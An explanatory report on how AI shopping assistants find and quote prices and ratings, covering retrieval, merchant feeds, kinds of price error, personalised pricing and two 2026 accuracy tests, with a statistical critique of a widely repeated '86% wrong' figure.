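# How reliable are the prices and ratings that AI assistants find by searching the web?

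## What happens when someone asks an AI assistant for a price?

AI assistants are chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on language models, which are programs that learn to write from a very large body of text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity. All of them can search the web before they answer, and shoppers use them to find and compare products, check prices and learn what earlier buyers thought. The answers often include figures, such as a price or a star rating. A figure may be right, but it may also be out of date, belong to another product or seller, or have no source at all. Which of these happens depends on what the software does between the question and the answer, most of which the shopper can't see.

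Estimates of how many people shop this way depend on what counts as use. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* draws on an April 2026 survey of 19,122 US consumers, about 30% of whom had used an AI tool to help with a purchase. Of the 2,650 users L.E.K. questioned further, 83% had used a stand-alone assistant such as ChatGPT, 73% the AI answers inside a search engine, and 48% an assistant on a retailer's own site. The National Retail Federation, the trade body of US retailers, asks people about their plans and gets higher numbers. It found that 49% of consumers planned to use AI for their 2026 holiday purchases, according to *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026). For the Black Friday weekend alone, the figure was 59% of shoppers, according to *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*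 (Bisaha, 2026).

Links from AI assistants have so far brought little traffic to shops' websites, less than 0.5% of the total in L.E.K. Consulting's data. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) reports that the software company Adobe expected AI-assisted traffic to US retail sites to rise 130% in the 2026 holiday season. Click counts leave out people who read a price in the chat and never follow the link, so the quoted prices probably reach many more people than the traffic suggests.

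### From the question to the search

Suppose a shopper names a cordless vacuum cleaner, or uploads a photo of one, and asks, "What does this vacuum cleaner cost, and is it well rated?" A language model by itself can only continue a text, so the code around it has to look up the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a textbook for graduate students, calls this code the harness. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, calls outside tools such as a search engine, returns the results to the model, and repeats this loop until the task is done.

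The system has to recognise a question as a shopping question before it uses its shopping features. OpenAI's current help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, says that ChatGPT can show products whenever a question suggests that the user wants to shop, and that it considers both the question and the user's saved preferences. If the user states a budget, ChatGPT gives price more weight. OpenAI says the model sometimes misreads what the user wants, and gives the example of someone who dislikes clowns and so is never shown a clown costume for their dog.

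The harder part of answering a price question is working out which product the shopper means. Makers often sell a basic version, a version for pet hair and last year's version under nearly the same name, at quite different prices. If the software picks the wrong one, the price will be wrong even if every later step works.

Next the model turns the question into search queries, a step engineers call query rewriting. The shopper's own sentence seldom works as a query, because "this vacuum cleaner" doesn't identify a product outside the conversation. One query might combine the product's model number with "price", and another might combine it with "reviews". These searches can return material of different ages from different websites, so the price in the final answer may come from one shop and the rating from another shop or a magazine.

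### What the search brings back

Retrieval means fetching material when someone asks a question, so that the model can read it before answering. The material can be much older than the question, and it comes in several forms.

The assistant may get only an extract, a few lines that a search engine has stored from a page. The extract may include a price, but that price dates from the search engine's last visit and may have changed since. A stored copy of the whole page gives the model more context but can be just as out of date. The assistant can also open the live page, but this is slower and works only if the shop's website allows automated visitors.

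On any page, the software still has to work out what each number means. A typical page for a vacuum cleaner might show the price, a crossed-out earlier price, a monthly instalment and the price of a spare filter. Many shops therefore add structured data, invisible labels that identify the parts of a page to a machine. Shopify, which sells software for online shops, gives the example of a label marking $89 as a price and 4.7/5 as a customer rating. Without these labels, the model has to infer from the surrounding text which number the user asked for.

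The remaining form of material is the product feed, a structured file or data connection, rather than a web page, through which a retailer sends its prices, stock and product details to a platform. *Agentic Commerce*, OpenAI's documentation for merchants, describes a feed containing identifiers, descriptions, prices, stock, images and delivery options, with a separate row for each colour or size that has its own price. OpenAI accepts feeds only from approved retailers. It recommends that they upload the entire feed once a day and send changes through the day over an API, a direct connection between two programs.

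OpenAI requires a price in every record but only recommends reviews, so a valid feed may include the vacuum cleaner's price but no reviews, which would then have to come from another source. Retailers can send promotions only through the API, so a shop that uploads only a daily file cannot send ChatGPT its separate promotions data. The file can also fall up to a day behind the shop's own website.

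According to *Implement the OpenAI module*, commercetools' guide for retailers who use its software, OpenAI uses the feed to enter products in ChatGPT's search index, and ChatGPT answers from that index. ChatGPT therefore works from a copy of the retailer's record rather than a direct connection to the shop's till. The copy is like the stored page, but tidier and usually more recent.

### How the model turns the material into an answer

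The harness now gives the model the question and the retrieved material, and the model writes a reply. If the material supports every claim in the reply, the reply is a grounded answer. A grounded answer can still be wrong about the shop's current price. If a stored page lists $399 but the shop raised the price to $449 this morning, the answer "$399" is grounded even though it is out of date.

Searching the web also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will take the price from the pages it finds. The model produces its reply a piece at a time, and each piece depends on both the text in front of it and the patterns it learned in training. A popular vacuum cleaner may have appeared on many pages in the training text, often next to its launch price, so the model may give that price from memory. Developers train and instruct their models to prefer the retrieved text, which makes this less likely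 but doesn't rule it out. The risk is presumably greatest when the retrieved pages name the product but give no price.

OpenAI says that the products ChatGPT shows depend partly on responses it generates before considering any new search results. This hardly matters to a shopper who has already picked a vacuum cleaner. But if a shopper asks which one to buy, training may have partly formed the shortlist before the search began, and products released since the model was trained start at a disadvantage.

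The reply usually has two parts, a written answer and one or more product cards, which are boxes beside the text showing a picture, price and rating. ChatGPT gained its cards in the spring of 2025. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains New Shopping Features With Visual Search and More* (2025) describes a scrollable row of cards with images, star ratings, prices and summaries of user reviews. Each card opens to show more details and a link to the retailer. OpenAI's account of the card's parts shows that it combines outside data with text the model writes, though it looks like a single database record.

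| Part of the card | Origin | OpenAI's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Third-party providers, or the merchant's own feed | Merchants' changes may take time to appear |
| Title and description | Providers' information, which ChatGPT may simplify | None specific to these |
| Label such as "Budget-friendly" | ChatGPT, from the information available to it | No guarantee, and not a verified statement |
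| Review summary | ChatGPT, from reviews on public websites | OpenAI does not verify the reviews |
| Star rating | Outside sources | OpenAI does not verify the ratings |

The labels are especially suspect because they sound like measurements. "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value, so the next card could show a cheaper vacuum cleaner without the label.

Even a correct price may not be the lowest available. The first price the shopper sees is normally from the first merchant on ChatGPT's list, and OpenAI ranks merchants by availability, price, quality, and whether they make the product or are its main seller. A maker with plenty of stock can therefore rank above a discounter who charges less. The other offers appear when the shopper selects the product, and ChatGPT may label the cheapest one "Best price". The label compares only the offers ChatGPT has on record,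 so there may be a cheaper one elsewhere.

### What the companies say about their data

Besides the caveats above, OpenAI's help page, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, includes advice to confirm the final price with the merchant, including taxes, fees and shipping, as well as availability and return terms. In the version online on 31 October 2026, OpenAI asked users to report price errors and said its partnerships did not influence the products shown. By 5 December, it had removed both passages but kept the statement that product results are not ads.

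Google draws on its Shopping Graph, a much older and larger database of products that supplies ordinary search results, advertisements and AI answers. According to Google's *Sources of shopping info*, the product names, descriptions, prices, images and reviews come from brands, retailers and other content providers. Google also uses the data for AI-written review summaries and recommendations. Since November 2025, shoppers in the United States have been able to see product listings, comparison tables and prices in the Gemini app, as Google announced in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*.

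Google sounds more confident than OpenAI about accuracy. In *Shop with AI Mode, use AI to buy and try clothes on*, an announcement about the conversational version of its search engine, Google promises "fresh and accurate information you can trust". It bases this promise on how often it refreshes its listings. Google (2026) said in April that it refreshes 2 billion of its more than 50 billion listings every hour.

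Two billion refreshes an hour would cover 4% of Google's 50 billion listings. If Google worked through all of them in turn, it would check each one about once every 25 hours. If it instead refreshes the same popular 2 billion every hour, the other 96% follow some slower schedule, so the price of a best-selling vacuum cleaner would be fresh but the price of an obscure one might not be. Either way, a refreshed listing is only as accurate as the information the seller sent. On a help page about its shopping service, Google says it can show current prices because the information comes directly from sellers, but it also says that sellers update the information "on a regular basis", which doesn't guarantee that the prices are current.

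The difference in tone between the two companies is poor evidence that one is more accurate. Google's promises come from announcements of new features, while OpenAI's cautions come mostly from a help page. OpenAI also refers to "up-to-date" details in its own announcements.

Shoppers who link a retailer's loyalty account to Gemini can get member-only prices, according to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*. Two people could therefore ask about the same vacuum cleaner at the same time and get different but correct prices.

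Much of the public description of shopping on Perplexity, an assistant that began as a search engine with written answers, comes from firms that sell software to online shops and want those shops to prepare for it. BigCommerce's *How Perplexity Shopping Is Changing the Way We Shop Online* describes live feeds of prices, availability, customer reviews and seller ratings from commerce platforms and other providers. Shopify adds that Perplexity builds its product cards from customer reviews. The Decoder reported when the cards appeared that Perplexity called them unsponsored and "unbiased", although large sellers who supply their product data directly improve their chances of a recommendation. When Fortune asked in 2024 how products were ranked, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said, "I think we don't understand it fully ourselves today."

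L.E.K. Consulting describes retailers' own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, as tools for finding and comparing products within one platform. These assistants can in principle read the same price database as the checkout, without relying on a feed or search index. That should make them better at stating the shop's own price. But the database doesn't show whether a product is cheaper elsewhere, and the ratings they give will tend to come from the shop's own customers.

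### Shopping research and its successors

On 24 November 2025, in the week of Black Friday, OpenAI added a slower, more thorough shopping feature to ChatGPT. In *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025), the company said that "hundreds of millions" of people already used ChatGPT to find and compare products. The user describes a need, and the assistant asks about budget, features and who the product is for. It then searches the web for prices, availability, reviews and specifications, and shows candidates as it finds them. The user can mark each one "Not interested" or "More like this", and the search adjusts. After a few minutes, the assistant produces a buyer's guide comparing the leading products.

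The tool used a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results. The training tasks all involved shopping and covered reading trusted sites, citing reliable sources and combining information from many pages. At launch, the tool relied on reading retailers' public product pages directly, so a shop that blocked automated visitors had to allow OpenAI's if it wanted to appear.

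When OpenAI launched shopping research, it warned that the feature might get product details such as price and availability wrong, and directed users to the merchant's site for the most accurate ones. In OpenAI's own test, shopping research scored 52% and ordinary ChatGPT search scored 37%, according to Search Engine Journal. The test measured whether the suggested products met the user's requirements, not whether the quoted prices matched the shop's.

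Axios' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT shopping tool before Black Friday* describes a reporter's launch-day test that confirmed the warning. The tool searched for the best price on a pair of Ugg slippers and returned $110 with a link, but the lowest price on the website was $150. A single test can't establish how common such errors are, but it shows that the linked page may not contain the price the tool gives.

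Our shopper with the vacuum cleaner would probably not have used this tool. OpenAI recommended shopping research for comparisons and trade-offs, and an ordinary ChatGPT response, which was quicker, for simple questions "like checking a price".

The following spring, OpenAI began relying more on product data sent by shops and less on reading their pages. *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 24 March, announced side-by-side comparisons of price, reviews and features for all users. To supply the data for these comparisons, OpenAI extended its Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format for exchanges between shops and ChatGPT, to cover product feeds and promotions. Target, Best Buy, The Home Depot, Wayfair and several other large chains had already joined. Merchants on Shopify did not need to do anything, because Shopify passes on their product data through its own catalogue.

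OpenAI also retreated from Instant Checkout, which let people pay inside the chat. It wrote that the first version had not given merchants enough flexibility, and that they could now use their own checkouts. Walmart went furthest, with an app inside ChatGPT that takes shoppers into a Walmart environment with its own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments. A side effect of the retreat is that shoppers who use a merchant's checkout see the merchant's own price before they pay, which helps with price reliability.

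It is unclear whether OpenAI still offers shopping research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for June to October 2026 contain no notice of its withdrawal, but the web address of its old help page now leads to the general article on shopping. According to the notes, shoppers could try on clothes virtually and save products for later from 1 October. On 7 October OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT, which can choose to present an answer as a side-by-side comparison or an interactive tool. It can also start to answer while it is still searching and add results as it finds them, so the shopper may be reading about the vacuum cleaner before the search for its price has finished.

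## What would make a quoted price or rating correct?

Nobody can check the claim "It costs $249" without knowing which version of the product it refers to, whether the product is new, who sells it, where and when, and whether the price includes tax. A checker who assumes different details from the assistant may report an error where there is none, or miss a real one.

### What a price belongs to

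Whether a quoted price is correct depends on the seller, currency, exact product, condition and delivery charge. OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, a guide for shops that send product data to ChatGPT, requires each record to name the seller and state the currency. The GTIN, the number in a product's barcode, identifies the exact item but is optional, so software may have to judge from names and descriptions whether two shops sell the same thing. The condition is also optional, and OpenAI may treat a blank as "new". If a shop forgets to mark headphones as refurbished, their genuine price could therefore look like a bargain on a new pair. A blank delivery charge means the charge is unknown, not that delivery is free.

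Under Google's *Product data specification*, a shop's main price must be one that any customer can pay without joining a membership programme, and member prices go in a separate field. Under the same rules, shops leave tax out of their prices in the United States and Canada but include value added tax or its equivalent everywhere else. Google also tells shops to write "C$" or "S$" on their pages for Canadian or Singapore dollars, since "$" alone could mean several currencies.

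Take an invented pair of headphones, the Tarn 2. On one afternoon, all five of these prices are correct:

| Price | What it buys | Whom it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| $249 | A new pair from the maker's US shop, before tax and delivery | Someone with exactly $250 to spend |
| $274.92 | The same pair with 8% sales tax and $6 delivery | Someone comparing it with other shops' prices before tax |
| $219 | A new pair from an electronics chain, for members only | A non-member, who would pay $249 there |
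| $179 | A refurbished pair from a seller on a marketplace | Someone buying a present, who assumes it is new |
| $329 | A new pair from the maker's Canadian shop, in Canadian dollars | A US shopper, who reads the figure as US dollars |

For a US shopper who gives no other details, $249 is the best short answer, because anyone in the country can buy a new pair at that price. The answer should still briefly mention tax and delivery.

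### What a rating belongs to

A rating is specific to a product, a platform, a scale, a number of reviews and a date. The Tarn 2, for example, has three defensible ratings. On the maker's site, 2,140 buyers have given it an average of 4.6 out of 5 since its launch two years ago. On the marketplace, which gives newer reviews more weight, it has 4.1 out of 5 from 310 buyers. A magazine gave it 78 out of 100 at launch, based on one tester's judgment.

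Suppose that a software update in September made the headphones lose their connection. The 4.6 is based mostly on older reviews, so it would mislead someone buying today. The 4.1 reflects the fault, but the marketplace pools reviews of new and refurbished pairs, so it may put off someone who wants a new pair. The 78 looks mediocre to a reader who doesn't know that this magazine seldom gives more than 80.

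The magazine's score can convert to different star ratings because star scales start at different numbers. OpenAI asks shops for ratings from 0 to 5, while Google's *Review snippet (Review, AggregateRating) structured data*, a guide for websites, assumes a scale from 1 to 5 unless the site states another. A score of 78 out of 100 becomes 3.9 on the first scale and about 4.1 on the second. The magazine's rating is therefore either below the marketplace's or level with it, depending on which scale is used, and the shopper isn't shown which one that is.

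Real ratings are no simpler. Amazon says that it gives newer reviews more weight, that a product's star rating changes as its reviews age, and that the rating is not a plain average. According to the British consumer organisation Which?, the overall rating also includes reviews from other countries and ratings that buyers leave with one tap and no text. After Amazon introduced one-tap ratings in late 2019, the average for its top 100 products rose from 4.1 to 4.4 by December 2020, so an older 4.4 may not be comparable with a newer one.

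It can also be unclear what a rating covers. OpenAI tells shops that pool reviews across colours or sizes to attach the pooled rating to each version, so the rating for white headphones may come mostly from buyers of the black ones. Ratings of the shop itself go in a separate field. An assistant that confused shop ratings with product ratings could report praise for fast delivery as praise for the headphones' sound.

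### Kinds of error and how to tell them apart

Suppose a shopper in the United States asks what a new Tarn 2 costs, and the correct answer is $249 from the maker. The assistant could go wrong in six ways, each with its own test:

| Error | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | "$279", the maker's price until last Tuesday | A dated copy of the same listing shows the figure, but the current listing doesn't |
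| Wrong item or variant | "$149", the price of the cheaper Tarn 2 Lite | The figure belongs to another model, version or condition |
| Wrong seller or region | "$329", the Canadian price | The product is right, but the figure belongs to another shop or country |
| Misattributed | "$249, according to a magazine review" that gives no price | The named source doesn't contain the figure, which may still be right |
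| Invented | "$259", which appears on none of the retrieved pages | The retrieved material contains neither the figure nor the numbers needed to calculate it |
| True but misleading by omission | "$219 at the electronics chain", with no mention of membership | The figure is right, but a missing condition would change what the shopper pays or chooses |

The same tests apply to ratings. An assistant that credits the 4.6 rating to the magazine has misattributed it, and one that quotes 4.1 for the Tarn 2 Lite has the wrong item.

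The categories can overlap, since a price can be both out of date and for the wrong model. A price for the wrong item or seller is also misattributed in a loose sense, because the assistant has credited it to something it doesn't belong to. The more specific category is more useful when a checker can identify it, because confusing two models is a different fault from citing the wrong magazine.

Whether a price or rating is correct is a separate question from whether its source supports it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of AI systems that search the web, had human annotators judge the two separately. For example, a correct price can come with a broken link, and a price that matches its source can be out of date.

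A launch price that comes from the model's training data is a borderline case because it was once true, but it counts as invented if nothing the assistant retrieved supports it. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a classification of the failures of AI search systems, likewise groups answers from training data with guesses. It has a separate label for true facts that the system attached to the wrong target.

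An outsider often can't tell which error has occurred. If an assistant quotes $279 and the maker's page lists $249, the $279 may be old, come from another shop, or have no source. Telling these apart requires the text that the model read, but assistants normally link to their sources without showing that text.

A working link proves little by itself, as the Axios reporter's search for slippers showed. *AgenticShop* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose products for particular shoppers, found answers with valid product links but wrong prices. Some described products as within the shopper's budget when the real price was above it. Others described products in detail but gave links the model had made up.

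### When shops charge different people different prices

Most tests of AI assistants treat the price on the retailer's own page at the time of checking as the correct answer. That works only if the page shows everyone the same price, but Instacart, a US service for ordering groceries from many chains, showed different people different prices for the same item.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, run in September 2025, of whether shoppers are shown different prices for the same items. Groundwork, a think tank, ran them with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union. Groundwork and Consumer Reports both campaign against such pricing. Volunteers selected the same shop, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. Most did this on video calls, but one group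 sat together in a conference room. The researchers received prices from 437 people and analysed the 193 whose records were complete and correct.

More than one price appeared for 74% of the items. Where prices differed, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway shop in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on who was looking. These results show that several prices existed at once, even though the volunteers were not representative of the US population.

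Age, income, race, gender and past use of Instacart did not explain the differences. That fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, without using personal data. Instacart also said that most customers saw the "standard price". At a Safeway in Seattle, most of the volunteers (62%) saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins crackers, $4.89, while 22% saw $4.69, 8% saw $4.31 and 8% saw $3.99.

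With these proportions, two people chosen at random would see the same price about 45% of the time (0.62² + 0.22² + 0.08² + 0.08²). If an assistant's software and a human tester were each shown a price at random in this way, the assistant could report its price accurately and still look wrong 55% of the time. Wheat Thins are an unfavourable example, since about a quarter of the items had one price for everybody.

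Discounts varied too. All the volunteers at the Seattle shop saw a packet of saltine crackers at $3.99, but the crossed-out reference price (the "was" price against which a shop presents a discount) was $5.93 for some, $5.99 for others and $6.69 for the rest. The discount was therefore either 33% or 40%, and an assistant that reported one of these figures would have been right for some shoppers and wrong for others.

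The tests also showed that it can be hard to tell which company a price belongs to. Two of the five shops were Target stores, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge. An assistant that presented one of these Instacart prices as Target's would have named the wrong seller.

Other prices depend on where the buyer is. New York City Council cited an investigation in which a 55-inch television in Target's app cost $499 or $599, depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its car park (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*).

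When prices vary like this, the correct price depends on the buyer. Shoppers need to know what the shop will charge them, and a tester using another account can't see that. The fairest check is to look up the price from several accounts and places at nearly the same time, and count a quoted price as wrong only if it falls outside the range of prices they show. Few testers would have the resources to do that for hundreds of products. Smalley (2026) notes in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that public evidence of personalised prices is limited, so the listed price is still a reasonable standard for most goods. It is a weaker standard for groceries, flights and taxi rides, where people most suspect personalised pricing.

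Instacart ended its item price tests on 22 December 2025, about two weeks after the findings came out. But it told Consumer Reports that shops and food brands could keep testing promotions and discounts on customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*), so two shoppers may still get different offers on the same item.

Regulators have since turned to prices based on personal data. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed to warn companies that hiding their use of such pricing could break the law (Hong, 2026, *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’*). On 28 October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). On 12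 November the New York City Council passed a ban on the practice, a month after Seattle's became law. New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have similar laws.

These measures will not bring back one price for everyone. New York City's bill allows loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such as students and veterans, so the Tarn 2 could still cost $219 for members and $249 for everyone else. A ban on using personal data might not have stopped Instacart's tests either, if the company did assign prices at random.

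## How often are the quoted prices wrong?

In the autumn of 2026, two firms compared prices that AI assistants quoted with the prices on retailers' own websites. One found that about 15% of the quoted prices were wrong, and the other found about 21%. These are the most direct estimates so far, but neither is very reliable. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject, and the second test covered only 58 prices, all from the week of Black Friday, when prices change unusually fast. Several other figures, including an often-repeated 86%, don't measure how often prices are wrong.

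Opinions about how often the prices are wrong are easier to find than measurements. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that rival companies' shopping agents often show incorrect prices and delivery estimates (Fortune, 2025). He may be right, but Amazon has its own assistant and gains if shoppers distrust the others.

### Quoted prices against listed prices

Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims against evidence, published the larger test in September 2026. It put 220 shopping questions to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). The products included laptops, televisions, mattresses, sunscreen and robot vacuum cleaners. Product.ai asked each version every question five times, since a chatbot's answers can vary, and collected 8,794 of the 8,800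 possible answers.

About a tenth of the answers, 913 in all, contained a price that Product.ai could verify. It counted a price as correct if it matched the current listed price, and 85% did. The other 15%, roughly 137 answers, were off by a median of $300, so about one in 13 of the prices checked was wrong by $300 or more. The News International reported in October on a separate problem, which is what assistants do when a shop posts no price.

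Small errors were rare. *Study* (Cawley, 2026), an article for the technology site Tech.co, quotes Product.ai's researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". About one wrong price in ten was off by as much as $500. If most of the errors came from prices changing by a few dollars between updates, there should have been many small errors. Large errors are more consistent with an expired sale price, or the price of another model or size. For example, a king-size mattress can easily cost $300 more than a single of the same make.

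The $300 figure also depends on which products Product.ai asked about. It would be 15% of the price of a $2,000 laptop and 60% of the price of a $500 television, while any plausible error on a bottle of sunscreen would be far smaller. Errors on cheaper goods are likely to be smaller in dollars, but not necessarily less frequent.

Product.ai's business depends on people wanting product claims checked, so it benefits from results that make assistants look unreliable. It also chose the questions and decided which prices it could verify, though none of this shows that its count is wrong. Perplexity rejected the criticism and said it focuses on accuracy. The companies behind the other three assistants did not respond.

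*Keetrax finds AI price search often wrong Black Friday test* (MacAndrew, 2026) describes the second test, in which the e-commerce agency Keetrax looked at what assistants told shoppers in New Zealand. Keetrax asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode (the conversational version of Google's search engine) 20 questions that a shopper might ask about Black Friday deals. It then picked 12 quoted deals from each assistant at random and looked them up on the retailers' own sites the same afternoon. It could check 58 of the 60, and 12 of those were wrong.

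The random selection kept Keetrax from choosing the deals that made the assistants look worst, and the same-day check left little time for a correct price to change. But the questions were about temporary offers in the busiest sales week of the year, and an assistant that does badly with those may do better with regular prices at other times. Keetrax also has an interest in the result, since it works for online shops and publishes an index of the shops and brands that assistants recommend.

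Half of the 12 errors made the product look cheaper than it was. Three assistants each quoted too low a price for an air fryer at Briscoes, a homeware chain (prices are in New Zealand dollars). Google AI Mode gave $79 for a Brabantia model that cost $299.99, and Claude gave $160 for a Russell Hobbs that cost $399.99. Gemini gave $99, from an offer that had ended, for a Zip model that cost $379.99.

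In the other six cases the shop charged less than the assistant said. In the largest error of the test, Google AI Mode described a barbecue at Heathcotes, a family-owned retailer, as "sitting at the higher end around $4,299", when Heathcotes was selling it for $1,047. Errors in this direction are more likely to go unnoticed, because a shopper who is quoted too low a price is likely to visit the shop's page and see the real one, but few people would visit Heathcotes after being quoted four times the real price.

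Danielle Martel, Keetrax's managing director, told the broadcaster RNZ that the assistants were probably picking up old prices, but might also be making prices up (Edmunds, 2026, *Warning AI might send you specials that don't exist*). Keetrax didn't examine the material that the assistants had retrieved, so its test can't show where the wrong prices came from.

Error rates of 15% or 21% are easier to judge against the errors shops make in their own prices. Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* (2026) cites a Guardian investigation of American dollar stores, in which inspectors at one North Carolina shop scanned 300 items and found that 69 of them, or 23%, cost more at the till than on the shelf. That was about ten times the error rate the state allows. Because the shop was notorious rather than typical, the state's limit is the more useful comparison,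 and an assistant that is wrong 15% of the time would far exceed it.

### How much such small samples can show

Keetrax called its test a one-day snapshot and asked readers to treat the results for each assistant as counts, not ratings. That caution is justified, because an assistant that gets one price in five wrong over the long run could get seven or 17 wrong in a random batch of 58, rather than the expected 11 or 12. Twelve errors in 58 prices are compatible with a true error rate of about 12% to 33%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Product.ai's 15% is well inside that range, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

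The range is much wider for a single assistant. ChatGPT got all 12 of its prices right, but an assistant that gets 22% of prices wrong would still have about a 5% chance of doing that (0.78^12). An assistant with a lower error rate would have a better chance. Twelve correct prices out of 12 therefore rule out only error rates above about 22%, which is a little more than the average for all five assistants together.

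At the other end, Google AI Mode had four errors among its 11 checkable prices, which could result from a true error rate anywhere from 15% to 65%. If all five assistants were equally accurate, their scores would still spread this widely by chance somewhat more than one time in ten. The ranking may reflect real differences in accuracy, but Keetrax's test can't establish that.

Product.ai also published a rate of "costly errors" for each service, which provides a rough check on Keetrax's counts. The table shows both. Keetrax couldn't check two of its 60 deals. One came from Google AI Mode and the other from Perplexity, Claude or Gemini, so the total for each of those three could be off by one.

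| Assistant | Costly errors, free version (Product.ai) | Costly errors, paid version (Product.ai) | Wrong prices (Keetrax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | – | 17% | 0 of 12 |
| Perplexity | – | 14% | 1 of 11 or 12 |
| Claude | 44% | 21% | 3 of 11 or 12 |
| Gemini | 56% | 54% | 4 of 11 or 12 |
| Google AI Mode | – | – | 4 of 11 |

In both tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity did better than Claude, and Claude did better than Gemini. The two firms asked different questions in different countries, so their similar rankings are better evidence than either test alone. But the columns don't measure the same thing. The six published rates of costly errors average 34%, more than double the 15% of prices that failed to match, so "costly errors" presumably include more than wrong prices. The News International reports the rates but doesn't explain what made an error costly.

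Claude's free version made costly errors about twice as often as its paid version, while Gemini's paid version was almost no better than its free one. Test results that don't specify the version may therefore not apply to the one a reader uses.

Even Product.ai's error rate of 15% is less precise than its sample of 913 prices suggests. If the prices concerned 913 unrelated products, the true rate would lie between about 13% and 17%. But Product.ai put each question to eight versions five times, which gives 40 answers per question, so as few as 23 questions could have supplied all the prices. Answers to the same question tend to be wrong together, for instance when every assistant finds the same outdated page, so the fortieth answer adds much less information than the first. In the most extreme case, where all 40 answers to a question are right or wrong together, the study would amount to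 23 independent prices and the range would widen to about 6% to 34%. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two calculations, with 15% as a sensible central estimate.

### Why "wrong 86% of the time" is a misreading

Product.ai found that 85% of the prices it could check were right. The most widely repeated figure from its study contradicts this. The headline of Cawley's article says that AI shopping assistants "Are Wrong 86% of the Time", and the text repeats the claim.

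The 86% is the share of questions on which answers contradict one another. Product.ai found what it called a repeatable factual conflict on about 189 of the 220 questions, each of which had 40 answers. If 36 answers give a price of $249 and four give $279, the question counts as a conflict, although 90% of the answers may be correct.

If 40 independent answers to a question each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 were right would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. Some discrepancy would therefore appear on about 87% of questions, even though 95% of the answers were correct.

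The toy case is only an illustration, and its match with Product.ai's 86% is a coincidence. Product.ai counted repeatable conflicts, whereas the toy case counts every error, even one that occurs only once. If an error counted only when the same version made it in at least two of its five attempts, independent errors at the same 5% rate would produce a conflict on only about 17% of questions.

Real errors aren't independent, however. An assistant that reads the same outdated page five times will probably give the same outdated price each time. Answers also contain more than one fact. Suppose each of the eight versions states five facts about a product, such as its price, weight and battery life, and repeats them on every attempt. If 5% of those facts are wrong, each question again has 40 separate chances of an error, and about 87% of questions again show a conflict, which now recurs on every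 attempt. A conflict rate of 86% could therefore come from a low error rate for each fact, but a much less accurate set of assistants could also produce it.

Longer answers raise the conflict rate for the same reason. Questions that asked an assistant to compare two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions. A comparison involves about twice as many facts. If the facts about one product are free of conflict 25% of the time, the facts about two products are both free of conflict about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). That alone would raise the conflict rate from 75% to 94%, even if the assistants were no worse at comparing products than at looking up facts. Cawley nevertheless presents the 97% as the share of comparisons that were incorrect.

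Two answers can also conflict when both are right. For the invented Tarn 2 headphones, one assistant might give $249 before tax and another $274.92 with tax and delivery. Assistants can also all agree on a wrong price, when they repeat the same expired offer. Product.ai's definition partly covers the second case, because it includes outdated products that assistants presented as current. The 86% therefore mixes contradictions with errors, which makes it even harder to turn into an error rate.

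A shopper who uses only one assistant will find it more useful to know how often that assistant contradicts itself. The free version of Gemini did so most often, giving inconsistent answers to the same question 29% of the time. A shopper can check for this by asking the same question twice, although two matching answers may both be wrong.

Product.ai also published a survey, reported by Business Journal Daily, in which 86% of the shoppers who used AI said they checked its recommendation against another source before buying. This figure is unrelated to the 86% conflict rate, and the match is a coincidence.

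Similar confusion could arise over Google's prices. Shopifreaks' *Google AI Mode shows products as more expensive than Google Shopping* (2026) reports on a study by Productrise, which tracked more than 2 million product listings in August 2026. When the same product appeared in both AI Mode and Google's ordinary search results, its prices differed 38.1% of the time. On average, the matched products cost 21.6% more in AI Mode.

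The 38.1% isn't an error rate either, because AI Mode and ordinary search may show offers from different sellers, and both prices can be exactly what those sellers charge. The matched products are also an unusual group, because only 1.28% of the products in ordinary search appeared in AI Mode for the same search on the same day. Still, a correct price in AI Mode may be higher than the price a shopper could find through ordinary search.

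### Do the recommended products fit the budget?

Academic researchers have mostly tested whether the products an assistant recommends meet the shopper's requirements, and budget is only one of many. Scores on these tests are much lower than Product.ai's 85%, mainly because the task is harder.

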